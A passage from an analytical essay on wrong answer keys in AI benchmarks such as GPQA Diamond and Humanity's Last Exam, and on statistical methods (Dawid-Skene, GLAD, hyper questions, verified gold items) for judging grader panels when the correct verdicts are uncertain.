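The genomics question shows how that could happen. Both popular answers include mismatched reference genomes and wrong ID conversion, and both leave out incompatible file formats, which usually make a program stop with an error. The answers differ only on whether to include inconsistent chromosome names. The first chromosome is "chr1" in some files and "1" in others. A program that looks for "1" in a file full of "chr1" typically finds nothing, and most analysts will notice an empty result. A mismatched reference genome is harder to notice. The same position exists in two versions of the human genome but may lie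 in a different gene in each, so the output looks normal but is wrong.

A model with little information about genomics has no basis for preferring any option. One trained on many complaints about chromosome names will include them as a well-known problem. To choose the keyed answer, it also needs the information that this problem is usually easy to notice. Similarly, on Sadler's question about the cause of night and day, students who knew a little more astronomy tended to choose the wrong answer about the earth's orbit.

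But the rival answer is also defensible. If only some records in a file use the other style, the program drops those and returns a plausible partial result. An analyst may also take an empty result to mean that a patient has no mutations in a region. People who have debugged many such analyses might disagree about how often this happens.

The star question looks more like a wrong key. Astronomers normally state abundances as logarithms relative to the sun, and the sun's values cancel in a comparison of two stars on that scale. The solar values for iron and magnesium supplied in the question would then be irrelevant. The two popular answers differ by a factor of about 3.2, or 10^0.5, which is the error that would result if the two solar values differed by 0.5 and the question's writer had mistakenly included them. So the models' answer of 3.9 may well be right, and an astronomer could check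 it in a few minutes.

The symmetry question may have two right answers. A molecule with C₃ₕ symmetry, like a flat pinwheel with three arms, looks the same after a third of a turn and after reflection in its own plane, but it has no mirror plane along its axis. The molecule in the answer key is a fairly rigid pinwheel of fused rings. Triisopropyl borate has three flexible arms around a boron atom, and they can also bend into a pinwheel, although nothing holds them there. It is also a right answer if the question covers any shape a molecule can take, rather than only its fixed shape.

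### Why the answers cannot settle it

Suppose that weak models choose each of four options 25% of the time, while 80% of the strongest models choose D and 10% choose B, the answer marked correct. The answer key may be wrong and D right, or B may be right and D a distractor that models with partial knowledge tend to choose. Both explanations predict the same table of answers, so no statistic computed from the table can be used to tell which is true.

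Testing more able respondents could help show whether B is right. If it is, its curve should eventually turn upwards, as the curve for the seasons question did once Sadler added Harvard astronomers. Newer models might be able enough to show this upturn, but GPQA has been public since 2023, and a model that had memorised the answer key would produce the same result.

Each flagged answer key in Diamond passed review by two specialists. This is some evidence from outside the response table, and a good reason not to side with the models automatically. But the evidence is limited, because two people can share a mistake, and the strong models may have learned theirs from the same kind of popular explanation.

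### What a later review found

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a new specialist review of all 198 Diamond questions. Seventeen of the 20 reviewers had a PhD in a relevant field. The reviewers disagreed with the question writer on seven questions (3.5%) and so marked them as unreliable. For several of the seven, one of the original specialists had already expressed doubt about the answer, so reading the old comments would have been an easy way to find them.

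Each reviewer saw a worked solution, which GPT-4 had rewritten in numbered steps from the writer's explanation, and had to say whether it was correct. Seeing the steps helps a reviewer find the one that fails, but it can also lead them to repeat the writer's mistake. The reviewers found no problems in 143 of the other 191 solutions and revised or rewrote 45. For the remaining three, they confirmed only that the rewriting had added no new errors, not that the original solution was right. The count of seven is therefore probably too low.

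The review can be used to estimate roughly how many of the six flags are justified. If 3.5% of Land and Bikel's 165 questions are unreliable, that is about six questions. Across all their benchmarks, the indicator flagged a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 judged wrong or subjective. At that rate, it would have flagged about three of the six unreliable questions, so about half of its six flags on Diamond would be justified. The estimate could easily be off by two in either direction, but it suggests that Land and Bikel were too generous in assuming that all six keys are correct.

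### Models that match 96% of the keys

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, or about seven misses. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score as of September 2026, at 95.45%, or nine misses.

These scores limit how many wrong keys can differ from the best models' answers. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong, so 20 wrong keys would limit its score to 90%. A score of 96.3% allows for about seven. Any further wrong keys must match the model's answers, because the model makes the same mistake as the writer, predicts the answer the writer intended, or was trained on the key.

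A model that matched the answer key on all 191 questions that Recchia and colleagues considered reliable, and missed the other seven, would score 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra's result is very close to this, but that may be a coincidence, because a total score doesn't show which questions the model missed. To find out, someone would have to compare the questions it missed with those seven and with Land and Bikel's six.

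The disputed keys now matter for rankings because first and third place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard are one percentage point, or two questions, apart. A model can rank higher by giving two wrong answers that match errors in the key.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Dropping it is reasonable for comparing models, but it means fewer new answers to the disputed questions, just when the list of questions worth checking has become short. Three specialists could each spend an hour on each of ten disputed questions for about $3,000 in total at the rate Rein's team paid. They should answer before they see the key, then read the writer's explanation alongside the best argument for the models' answer. The batch should also include a few questions that the best models get "right",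 because if every strong model matches a wrong key, that question won't appear on a list of their misses.

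## Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were chosen because models failed them

Two specialists answered every question in GPQA. Another hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), relied much more on AI models to choose its questions. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, and it now has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The organisers considered a question only if leading models got it wrong.

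Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), each with an answer and a worked solution. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. Questions with short written answers, which make up about three quarters of the final set, could be submitted only if every model got them wrong. A multiple-choice question was allowed even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

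Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked whether each question was hard enough, original, precisely worded and difficult to look up. The instructions allowed three to five minutes per question. Reviewers were also supposed to check that the answer was plausible, but could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or needed more than five minutes to solve the problem. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the best questions. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI.

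A reviewer could therefore approve a question without solving it. In many cases the models were the only respondents, and their answers had not matched the key.

### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

A model usually misses a question whose key is wrong, whether or not it knows the right answer. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models miss 95% of those and 10% of the sound ones. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

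$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.0475}{0.1425} = \frac{1}{3}$$

One submission in twenty had a wrong key, but one retained question in three does. The result depends heavily on how many sound questions the models miss:

| Wrong keys among submissions | Sound questions that the models miss | Wrong keys among retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 14% |
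| 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 2% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

The filter therefore gets worse as models improve. It did much less harm on GPQA, where the outsiders also missed most of the sound questions.

HLE's own figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, the pass rate was about 19%, so each percentage point of wrong keys among the submissions became about five points among the questions sent to reviewers. This is an upper estimate, because contributors could revise and resubmit questions, so there were fewer distinct questions than attempts. Still, a few careless contributors would have been enough to cause a serious problem.

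Grading errors pass through the filter in the same way. GPT-4o graded the models' answers against the key. Reviewers were warned in their instructions that it sometimes marked right answers wrong, and they had to discard any affected questions they noticed.

The filter does remove wrong keys when the models make the same mistake as the question's writer, because the models' answers match the key and the question is rejected as too easy. This might well have happened to the PSAT pyramid question. Most of the remaining wrong keys differ from the answers that the models of 2024 gave. These are easier to find from answer patterns, but only once some models answer the questions correctly.

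### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that in July 2025 FutureHouse audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from HLE, using independent specialists and Crow, its AI agent for searching the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answer keys and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

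The 29% figure depends more on judgment about which keys are wrong than on sampling error, because the audit apparently covered all the text-only questions in these subjects. If the 321 questions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Counting half of the debatable keys as wrong would raise the figure to about 40%. The figure could also be too high, because a published paper that contradicts a key can itself be mistaken.

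Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had run two audits of 200 questions each, in which specialists from American research universities checked the questions and the people who wrote them could answer objections. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar problems. The second gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. With 200 questions, the margin of error is again about five points.

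In response to FutureHouse, Phan and colleagues also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count a question as disputed, so the counting rule probably explains much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule with cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

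These are reasonable points, especially about unpublished experiments. But the question writers who answered the objections had an interest in defending their questions, and a benchmark is hard to check if it can't show where its answers come from. A single dissent is a good reason to look at a question again, but several reviews and the question writer's reply are a better basis for changing it.

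The organisers had also paid people to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, this programme ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers removed the confirmed errors and the questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. This left 2,500 questions on 3 April. Phan and colleagues later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending.

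### The 2026 re-verification

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, whereas FutureHouse looked at two subjects. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer key and its worked solution separately. Several models tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. When an item seemed repairable, two independent teams of specialists proposed corrections, and the experts chose between them or combined them.

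| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the 46% is not an error rate for the answer keys. The uncertain items often needed specialists the team didn't have, or rested on assumptions that the experts couldn't agree on. Many were in physics, engineering and the humanities.

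Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. In the table below, "changed items" are those where they altered the question or the answer key. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
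| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points overall, and none overtook another. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than the other models.

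We can also estimate roughly how many items changed from the scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed items and 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models. Some changes only fixed notation, so fewer than 26% of the items had a wrong answer key that the team could correct, although there may be more wrong keys among the uncertain items.

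Mathematics keys seem to be wrong about as often as biology keys, even though a proof can settle a mathematical answer. Among the items that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics keys and 38% of the biology and medicine keys invalid. If items in these subjects passed the first check at the average rate, about 27% or 28% of all their keys would be wrong. That is close to FutureHouse's estimate and well above the organisers' 15.4%.

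### Are the repairs right?

Some corrections are easy to confirm. One physics item concerns the binding energy of an exciton, an electron bound to the gap it left behind in a material. The original solution had a negative Rydberg energy, the quantity that sets the scale of the binding energies and has to be positive. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts (eV), with binding energies of 2 eV at the first level and 0.08 eV at the third. These fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material:

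$$E_n = \frac{Ry}{(n-\frac{1}{2})^2}, \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 2, \qquad \frac{0.5}{6.25} = 0.08$$

Another correction is more doubtful. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece, with a probability that depends on how likely the piece is under each model. Respondents had to give the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check where the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, on the grounds that the graphics processor uses different routines for drafting and checking, and they round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But someone who ran this check might well see a rate slightly below 1, and HLE's organisers wanted questions that drew on such hands-on experience, so the revision may have removed what the question was meant to test.

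The scores are another reason to check the repairs. On the other items, Gemini 3 Pro scores twice as high as Grok 4.1 Fast (48% against 24%), but on the repaired items it is only six points ahead. The selection effect may partly explain the smaller gap. A wrong key lets an easy question into the benchmark, and even a weaker model can answer it once the key is corrected, which would explain why Grok does so much better on the repaired items than on the rest.

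But the reviewers also saw the models' answers and may sometimes have adopted a popular one as the new key. In those cases, strong and weak models would match the key about equally often.

### What item analysis could show at release

Item analysis could have done little to find these faults in January 2025. Model scores in Phan and colleagues' paper ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Most items had a right answer from only one model or from none, and an item that every model misses has no discrimination. A miss by every model is suspicious in itself on Land and Bikel's preference pairs, but not on a question that asks for a number or a name.

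Even the models' abilities were uncertain. Phan and colleagues attribute the low but non-zero scores to randomness, since a model can miss a question once and get it right the next time, and they warn against treating small differences near zero as meaningful. Four of the eight models had also been used to filter the questions. A question that one of them could reliably answer was unlikely to be included, so the test was harder for them than for equally able models that weren't used in the filter.

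Model confidence also didn't help much in finding errors in the answer key. A confident miss may be a reason to recheck the key, but every model was badly overconfident at release, so such misses were common.

### Items that began to separate the models

Stronger models have since answered many of these questions correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page has right-or-wrong results for 19 later models and systems on 1,792 items, with scores of up to 52%. One item asks for the incense pattern associated with chapter 39 of *The Tale of Genji*. In the Japanese game of Genji-kō, players smell five incense sticks and say which ones match. There are 52 possible patterns, each traditionally linked to a chapter. The answer key pairs stick 1 with 4 and stick 3 with 5, and leaves 2 on its own.

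The answer is written out, so this question could enter the exam only if every model in the 2024 filter missed it. Now 78% of the models tested on it match the key. Claude Opus 4.5 gets it right, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a lower overall score, gets it wrong because it treats the patterns as ordered by how many groups they contain. A guess would match the key only once in 52 tries, so this many matches are good evidence that the key is right. The evidence would be weaker if the models had memorised HLE's published answers or found the same web page as the question's writer.

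Some other items still have no correct responses. One asks which of several statistical models correctly describes some simulated data, and the keyed answer is D. Grok 4 chose the first option, arguing that the data can be negative and so require a normal distribution. It also noticed what looked like a syntax error in that option but dismissed it as a copying mistake. The key may be right if the writer included the error deliberately as a trap; otherwise, the question may need repair. A statistician who knows the software could check this quickly.

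The Stanford data also include too few answers for most items. Only 39% of the cells are filled, or about seven answers per item. The models answered different sets of questions, so their average scores aren't directly comparable. The highest-scoring system is an ensemble that draws on other models' answers.

Zhai and colleagues' results show that faulty items can separate models of different ability almost as well as other items do. With the original keys, Gemini 3 Pro's odds of matching the key were about 2.9 times Grok's on the unchanged items and 2.6 times on those that later needed changes. As a group, the faulty items did look harder than the rest. The group average may hide individual items with negative discrimination, since the group also includes sound questions with bad notation, which able models could still answer.

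Checking the questions that the best model missed may be a quicker way to find faulty ones. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had the top score in August 2026, at 55.5%, so it missed 44.5%. If 15.4% of all the questions are faulty and the model missed every one of those, they account for about a third of its misses. If 26% are faulty, they account for more than half. This is the same calculation as for the original filter. The share will grow as models learn to answer more of the sound questions. By November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) was comparing new models on HLE-Diamond, which, judging by its name, is a selection from the original questions.

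## Panels of graders when no answer key exists

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam came with a proposed answer, but when a company asks a panel to grade its chatbot's answers, there may be no record of the correct grades. The provisional-key method in the first section tested the majority answer against scores on other items, which had trustworthy keys. Without those keys, the analyst has to estimate the graders' ability from the same votes that the estimates will be used to weight.

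### Estimating the verdicts and the graders together

The standard method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knows the true response.

Their model gives each grader a table of error rates, where $e_g(k \mid c)$ is the probability that grader g votes k when the right verdict is c. A single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on one type of item. Ipeirotis (2011) shows the table for a person who labelled websites G or X. This person marked 99.9% of the G sites correctly, but also marked 99.2% of the X sites as G. On a collection with few X sites, someone who always answers G would have high accuracy.

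The calculation goes in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as correct.
2. Compare each grader's votes with those verdicts to estimate the error rates.
3. Estimate the verdicts again, giving accurate graders more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that c is the right verdict on an output is proportional to

$$p_c \prod_g e_g(v_g \mid c)$$

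where $v_g$ is grader g's vote and $p_c$ is the share of all outputs whose right verdict is c. When the loop returns to step 2, an output with an 85% chance of being acceptable counts as 0.85 of an acceptable output and 0.15 of an unacceptable one.

GLAD, which Land and Bikel compared with their own indicator, adds the difficulty of each item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give the probability that grader i is right about item j as

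$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the grader's ability and $\beta_j > 0$ is the item's easiness. In one test, 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for the majority vote.

Both methods need a starting assumption about which side is right, because the model would fit the votes exactly as well if we reversed every verdict and changed every grader's error rates to match. Dawid and Skene's loop starts from the majority verdict, and GLAD starts from the assumption that most graders do better than chance. Either method can overrule a majority on one output if the minority has a better record on the others. But Baba (2018), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, warns that most such methods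 often fail when the majority is wrong, as happens on tasks that need highly specialised knowledge. *A Study of Unsupervised Adaptive Crowdsourcing* (2011) questions whether agreement with the majority is worth rewarding, since the value of agreement depends on how reliable the majority is.

A shared misconception also violates the models' assumptions. In GLAD, a grader with positive ability is right at least half the time on every item, however hard, so the model cannot represent an output that competent graders nearly always get wrong. Both methods also assume that graders' errors are independent given the right verdict, so they count six graders with the same false belief as six separate pieces of evidence.

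### Nine graders and ten outputs

Suppose nine graders judge whether each of ten chatbot answers is acceptable. Three are specialists who are always right. The other six each make two errors, scattered so that they never change a majority verdict. All six also share a misconception that makes them wrong on m other answers, where they outvote the specialists six to three.

Take one of those m outputs and see how often each grader agrees with the majority on the other nine. The majority is wrong on m − 1 of the nine, so a specialist agrees with it on the remaining 10 − m. A non-specialist is part of the majority on all nine except for their own two scattered errors, so they agree on seven. The rates are therefore

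$$\text{specialist: } \frac{10-m}{9} \qquad \text{non-specialist: } \frac{7}{9}$$

The analyst flags an output when the graders who reject the majority verdict on it agree with the majority on other outputs more often than the remaining graders do. The last column of the table gives the result of Dawid and Skene's loop, simplified to one accuracy per grader.

| m | Specialist's agreement | Non-specialist's agreement | What the comparison suggests | Final probability that the wrong majority is right |
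|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/9 | 7/9 | Majority probably wrong | about 0% |
| 2 | 8/9 | 7/9 | Majority probably wrong | 98% |
| 3 | 7/9 | 7/9 | Nothing | 99.7% |
| 4 | 6/9 | 7/9 | Majority probably right | 99.9% |

The flag disappears at m = 3, so three shared errors in ten outputs are enough to hide the misconception, even though the majority is still right about the other seven. Above m = 3, the specialists look like the weaker graders.

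When m = 1, the loop starts by estimating that the specialists are right 90% of the time and the others 80%. Six votes from the less accurate graders outweigh three from the specialists, so the wrong verdict gets a probability of 85%. But the 15% left for the right verdict slightly raises the specialists' estimated accuracy and lowers the others', and the wrong verdict's probability falls to 65%, 29% and 1% over the next three rounds. When m = 2, the loop starts by estimating that all nine graders are right 80% of the time, so the wrong verdict gets odds of 64 to 1 and the loop never corrects it.

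The specialists agree on all ten outputs, which would be surprising if they were only moderately accurate. At m = 2, the observed votes are about a hundred times as probable under a model in which the specialists are always right as under the solution the loop settles on. The loop doesn't find that model because it starts from the majority vote and only makes gradual improvements.

### Finding experts who agree across several questions

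*Hyper Questions* (Li, Baba and Kashima, 2017) uses this kind of agreement. A hyper question is a group of ordinary questions treated as one. If a grader answers A, B and C to three questions, their answer to the hyper question is "ABC". People who guess will seldom give the same string of answers, while people who know the subject often will.

For each hyper question, the method picks the most common string, even if only a few people gave it, and splits it back into answers to the single questions. Each question belongs to many hyper questions and so gets many answers, from which the method selects the final one by majority vote. Since the number of possible groups grows quickly, Li and colleagues suggested shuffling the questions 100 times and cutting each shuffled list into groups of five.

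In the nine-grader example, all three specialists give the correct string for every group. A non-specialist gives the group's shared wrong string only if neither of their scattered errors falls in the group. For groups that include a misconception output, the average number who do so is:

| Outputs in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the correct string | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
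| Non-specialists with the shared wrong string | 6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With groups of four or five, the specialists usually win, and these averages don't depend on m. The method therefore still works at m = 3 and above, where agreement with the majority no longer helps. But it works only because the non-specialists make scattered errors. If all six shared the misconception and made no other mistakes, they would give the same string and win every vote. The method finds the graders who agree with each other most consistently, who may not be right.

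Li and colleagues tested it on six sets of multiple-choice questions that required specialist knowledge. They recruited people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and everyone answered every question in a set. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) later compared several methods on the same data. The table shows the share of questions that each method answered correctly.

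| Subject | Questions | People | Best person | Majority vote | GLAD | Hyper questions | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 50 | 79% | 63% | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| English | 30 | 63 | 70% | 47% | 57% | 54% | 73% |
| Information technology | 25 | 36 | 84% | 76% | 72% | 83% | 80% |
| Medicine | 36 | 45 | 92% | 67% | 69% | 85% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 20 | 55 | 100% | 65% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
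| Science | 20 | 111 | 85% | 55% | 55% | 61% | 90% |

Hyper questions beat the majority vote on all six sets, but by only one or two questions on four of them. The large gains are on the medicine and Pokémon sets, where at least one person knew nearly everything. GLAD did worse than the majority vote on two sets.

Top-2, Kawase and colleagues' own method, measures how often each pair of people agree, then repeatedly removes the person who agrees least with those still left, until two remain. If those two agree on a question, the method uses their answer. Otherwise, it adds people back, starting with the last one removed, until two give the same answer. On three sets, Top-2 did better than the best person, which a plain majority vote never did.

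All of this assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. Even then, hyper questions can fail if there are too few experts. Kawase and colleagues simulated 100 people answering 50 five-option questions. With four experts who were each right 80% of the time, hyper questions got 81% of the answers right and the majority vote got 37%. With two experts who were each right 70% of the time, both methods got 27%. Two such experts both answer all five questions in a group correctly only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), while an average of about one and a half pairs among the 98 guessers give the same five answers by luck.

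Graders match by luck more often when they only choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Two people guessing at random give the same answers to five questions with five options once in 3,125 times, but they give the same five verdicts once in 32 times. To make lucky matches as rare as in the experiments, a group would need about twelve verdicts, and a specialist who is right 90% of the time gets all twelve right only 28% of the time. The analyst also needs graders who have all judged the same outputs, which large grading projects seldom arrange.

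### Adding outputs with verified verdicts

The votes alone cannot show whether graders who consistently agree are experts or share the same false belief. The most direct remedy is to mix in some outputs whose correct verdicts are known, without telling the graders which ones they are.

Even one verified output can make a large difference. Suppose m = 3 in the nine-grader example, and a specialist has verified the verdict on one of the three misconception outputs. If we fix that verdict in Dawid and Skene's loop and start from the majority verdict on the rest, the probability the loop assigns to the wrong verdict on the other two is 72% after the first round, 14% after the second and practically zero after the third. Without the verified output, it stayed at 99.7%.

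Checking an output that everyone had judged correctly would have added nothing, so the choice of outputs matters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend checking graders with questions that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 people who compared AI responses, such questions separated careful graders from careless ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". To find suitable questions, the researchers suggest having experts filter the comparisons about which a reward model is most certain.

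Testing graders on the comparisons that a model predicts with the highest confidence is a good way to catch people who aren't trying. It is less useful for finding people who know the subject, because those comparisons will mostly be easy, and a diligent grader with a misconception will get them right. A panel also needs some outputs that are hard for non-specialists to judge, preferably including some that contain the suspected misconception. The verdicts on these outputs should have been proved or checked against a good source, even if most graders would disagree with them.

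With verified outputs in place, the analyst can compute the same statistics as for an ordinary test:

1. Score each grader on the verified outputs only.
2. For each contested output, sort the graders by verdict.
3. Compare the verified scores of the graders who chose each verdict, using the point-biserial correlation or, on a large panel, option curves.
4. Flag the output if the majority verdict has a negative correlation.

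Suppose nine graders each judge 20 verified outputs and then a contested one. Six call the contested output acceptable, and their scores on the verified outputs are 17, 15, 14, 14, 13 and 12. The three who call it unacceptable scored 19, 18 and 16. The averages are 14.2 and 17.7, and the correlation with verified score is −0.75 for answering "acceptable" and +0.75 for answering "unacceptable". Only two of the 84 possible groups of three graders have a total score this high, so the pattern would appear by luck about 2% of the time. Across ten contested outputs with the same six-to-three split, the chance of seeing it at least once by luck rises to about one in five. The pattern is therefore a good reason to ask a specialist, but not to reverse the verdict.

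### How many verified outputs are enough

A grader's score on a few verified outputs is partly luck. The table shows the standard error of the score for a grader who is right 80% of the time, and the chance that the better of two graders gets the higher score, counting a tie as half.

| Verified outputs per grader | Standard error | 90% grader beats 70% grader | 85% grader beats 75% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
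| 10 | 13 points | 88% | 71% |
| 20 | 9 points | 95% | 79% |
| 50 | 6 points | 99.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 4 points | over 99.9% | 96% |

Twenty are usually enough to tell a specialist from a much weaker grader, but telling apart graders of similar ability takes 50 to 100. Liu, Cai and colleagues likewise advise using between a few tens and a hundred.

Noise in the scores also weakens the measured correlations. If the graders' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, a true correlation of 0.60 will appear as about 0.45 on average with 20 verified outputs and about 0.52 with 50. More verified outputs can't make up for a small panel. With nine graders, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about a third, even if we know every grader's true accuracy exactly.

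Other studies recommend fewer verified items because they have a different aim. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how to divide a fixed number of judgments between verified items and new ones so that the combined answers are most accurate. In their simplest model, each person gives a number, such as a price, and tends to guess too high or too low. With k verified items per person and r people per new item, the average squared error is

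$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the random error in one answer. Using one verified item doubles the error compared with knowing everyone's bias exactly, while using ten adds only 10%. More verified items leave fewer judgments for the new ones, and the best compromise is roughly the square root of the number of items each person handles, or about 10 out of 100.

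They found that even fewer verified items are enough if the analyst estimates the graders' accuracy and the correct answers together, as Dawid and Skene did. With 100 items per grader and 2,500 new items in all, the rule gives two verified items per grader. But this method needs fewer because it treats agreement with other graders as evidence of accuracy, which fails when most of them share a misconception. An analyst who suspects a shared misconception should score the graders on the verified items alone.

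The share of answers checked also matters. *CDAS* (2012), which describes a crowdsourcing system, reports that its estimates of workers' accuracy became stable once it checked more than 10% of their answers. A larger pool of verified items also stays useful for longer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that questions from a small pool repeat and workers learn to spot them.

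### Credentials and written reasons

*GPQA* chose its specialists by their training, which doesn't depend on the votes. But a credential has to match the question, and a medical degree may not be enough to judge the MMLU item on footballers' blood lactate. Ratings from earlier work are less reliable than degrees. *CDAS* found that workers' approval rates on Amazon's crowdsourcing site were distributed very differently from their accuracy on the task.

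Qualified graders also miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Individual graders found about a fifth of the errors that reviewers later confirmed, and the rate was low in all three groups.

When graders explain their answers in writing, reviewers can check their reasoning. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts label pieces of text on which AI models disagree and explain each choice. An AI model then uses the labels and explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions, so one explanation can improve how many similar texts are labelled. The experts see the texts in random order and without the models' answers, so those answers can't influence them.

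A grader's reasons can also mislead other graders. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged a passage alone, then read the earlier graders' comments and revised their judgment. Some who had seen no error at first reported one after reading the comments. The comments may have pointed out a real error, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive wrong comment could have the same effect. Recording the verdict before and after, as they did, at least shows how often comments change graders' minds.

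### Sending contested outputs to specialists

Cecil and Freedman's study is also a large test of sending doubtful outputs to specialists. They split the chatbot answers into short sections and sent 834 of them to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers. The initial human graders had disagreed about 402 of these sections. In another 389, only GPT-5, used as an AI judge, had reported an error. If Cecil and Freedman had sent only the sections that the human graders disagreed about, they would have missed just over half of the 834. No statistic based on the human votes could have flagged the other sections, because the human graders had not disagreed about them.

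| Who looked for errors | Errors found, by the medical experts' verdicts | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' verdicts | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass grader | 21% | 20% | 87% and 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% and 90% |

These rates are probably too high, because an error that neither the graders nor GPT-5 found never reached a reviewer and so doesn't count as missed.

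Majority voting works poorly when graders miss most errors. If each of three graders independently finds 20% of the errors, at least two of them will find the same error only 10% of the time, while at least one will find it 49% of the time. Since most reports from a single grader were right, it makes more sense to send a section to a specialist when any grader reports an error.

The study also shows that unanimous votes can be a misleading answer key. Of the sections on which all the first graders agreed, only six were judged to contain an error. By those verdicts, only 2% of GPT-5's reports were correct, and a developer would have rejected the model as useless. After specialists reviewed the disputed sections, the figure was 90%.

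The specialists weren't a perfect standard either. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them. But they judged 89% of the sections to be faulty, and two people who each picked 89% of the sections at random would agree about 80% of the time. In 12% of judgments, an expert wanted to do more research before deciding. Sections that have already divided other graders are harder than average, so one specialist's verdict on them may need a second opinion or a source.

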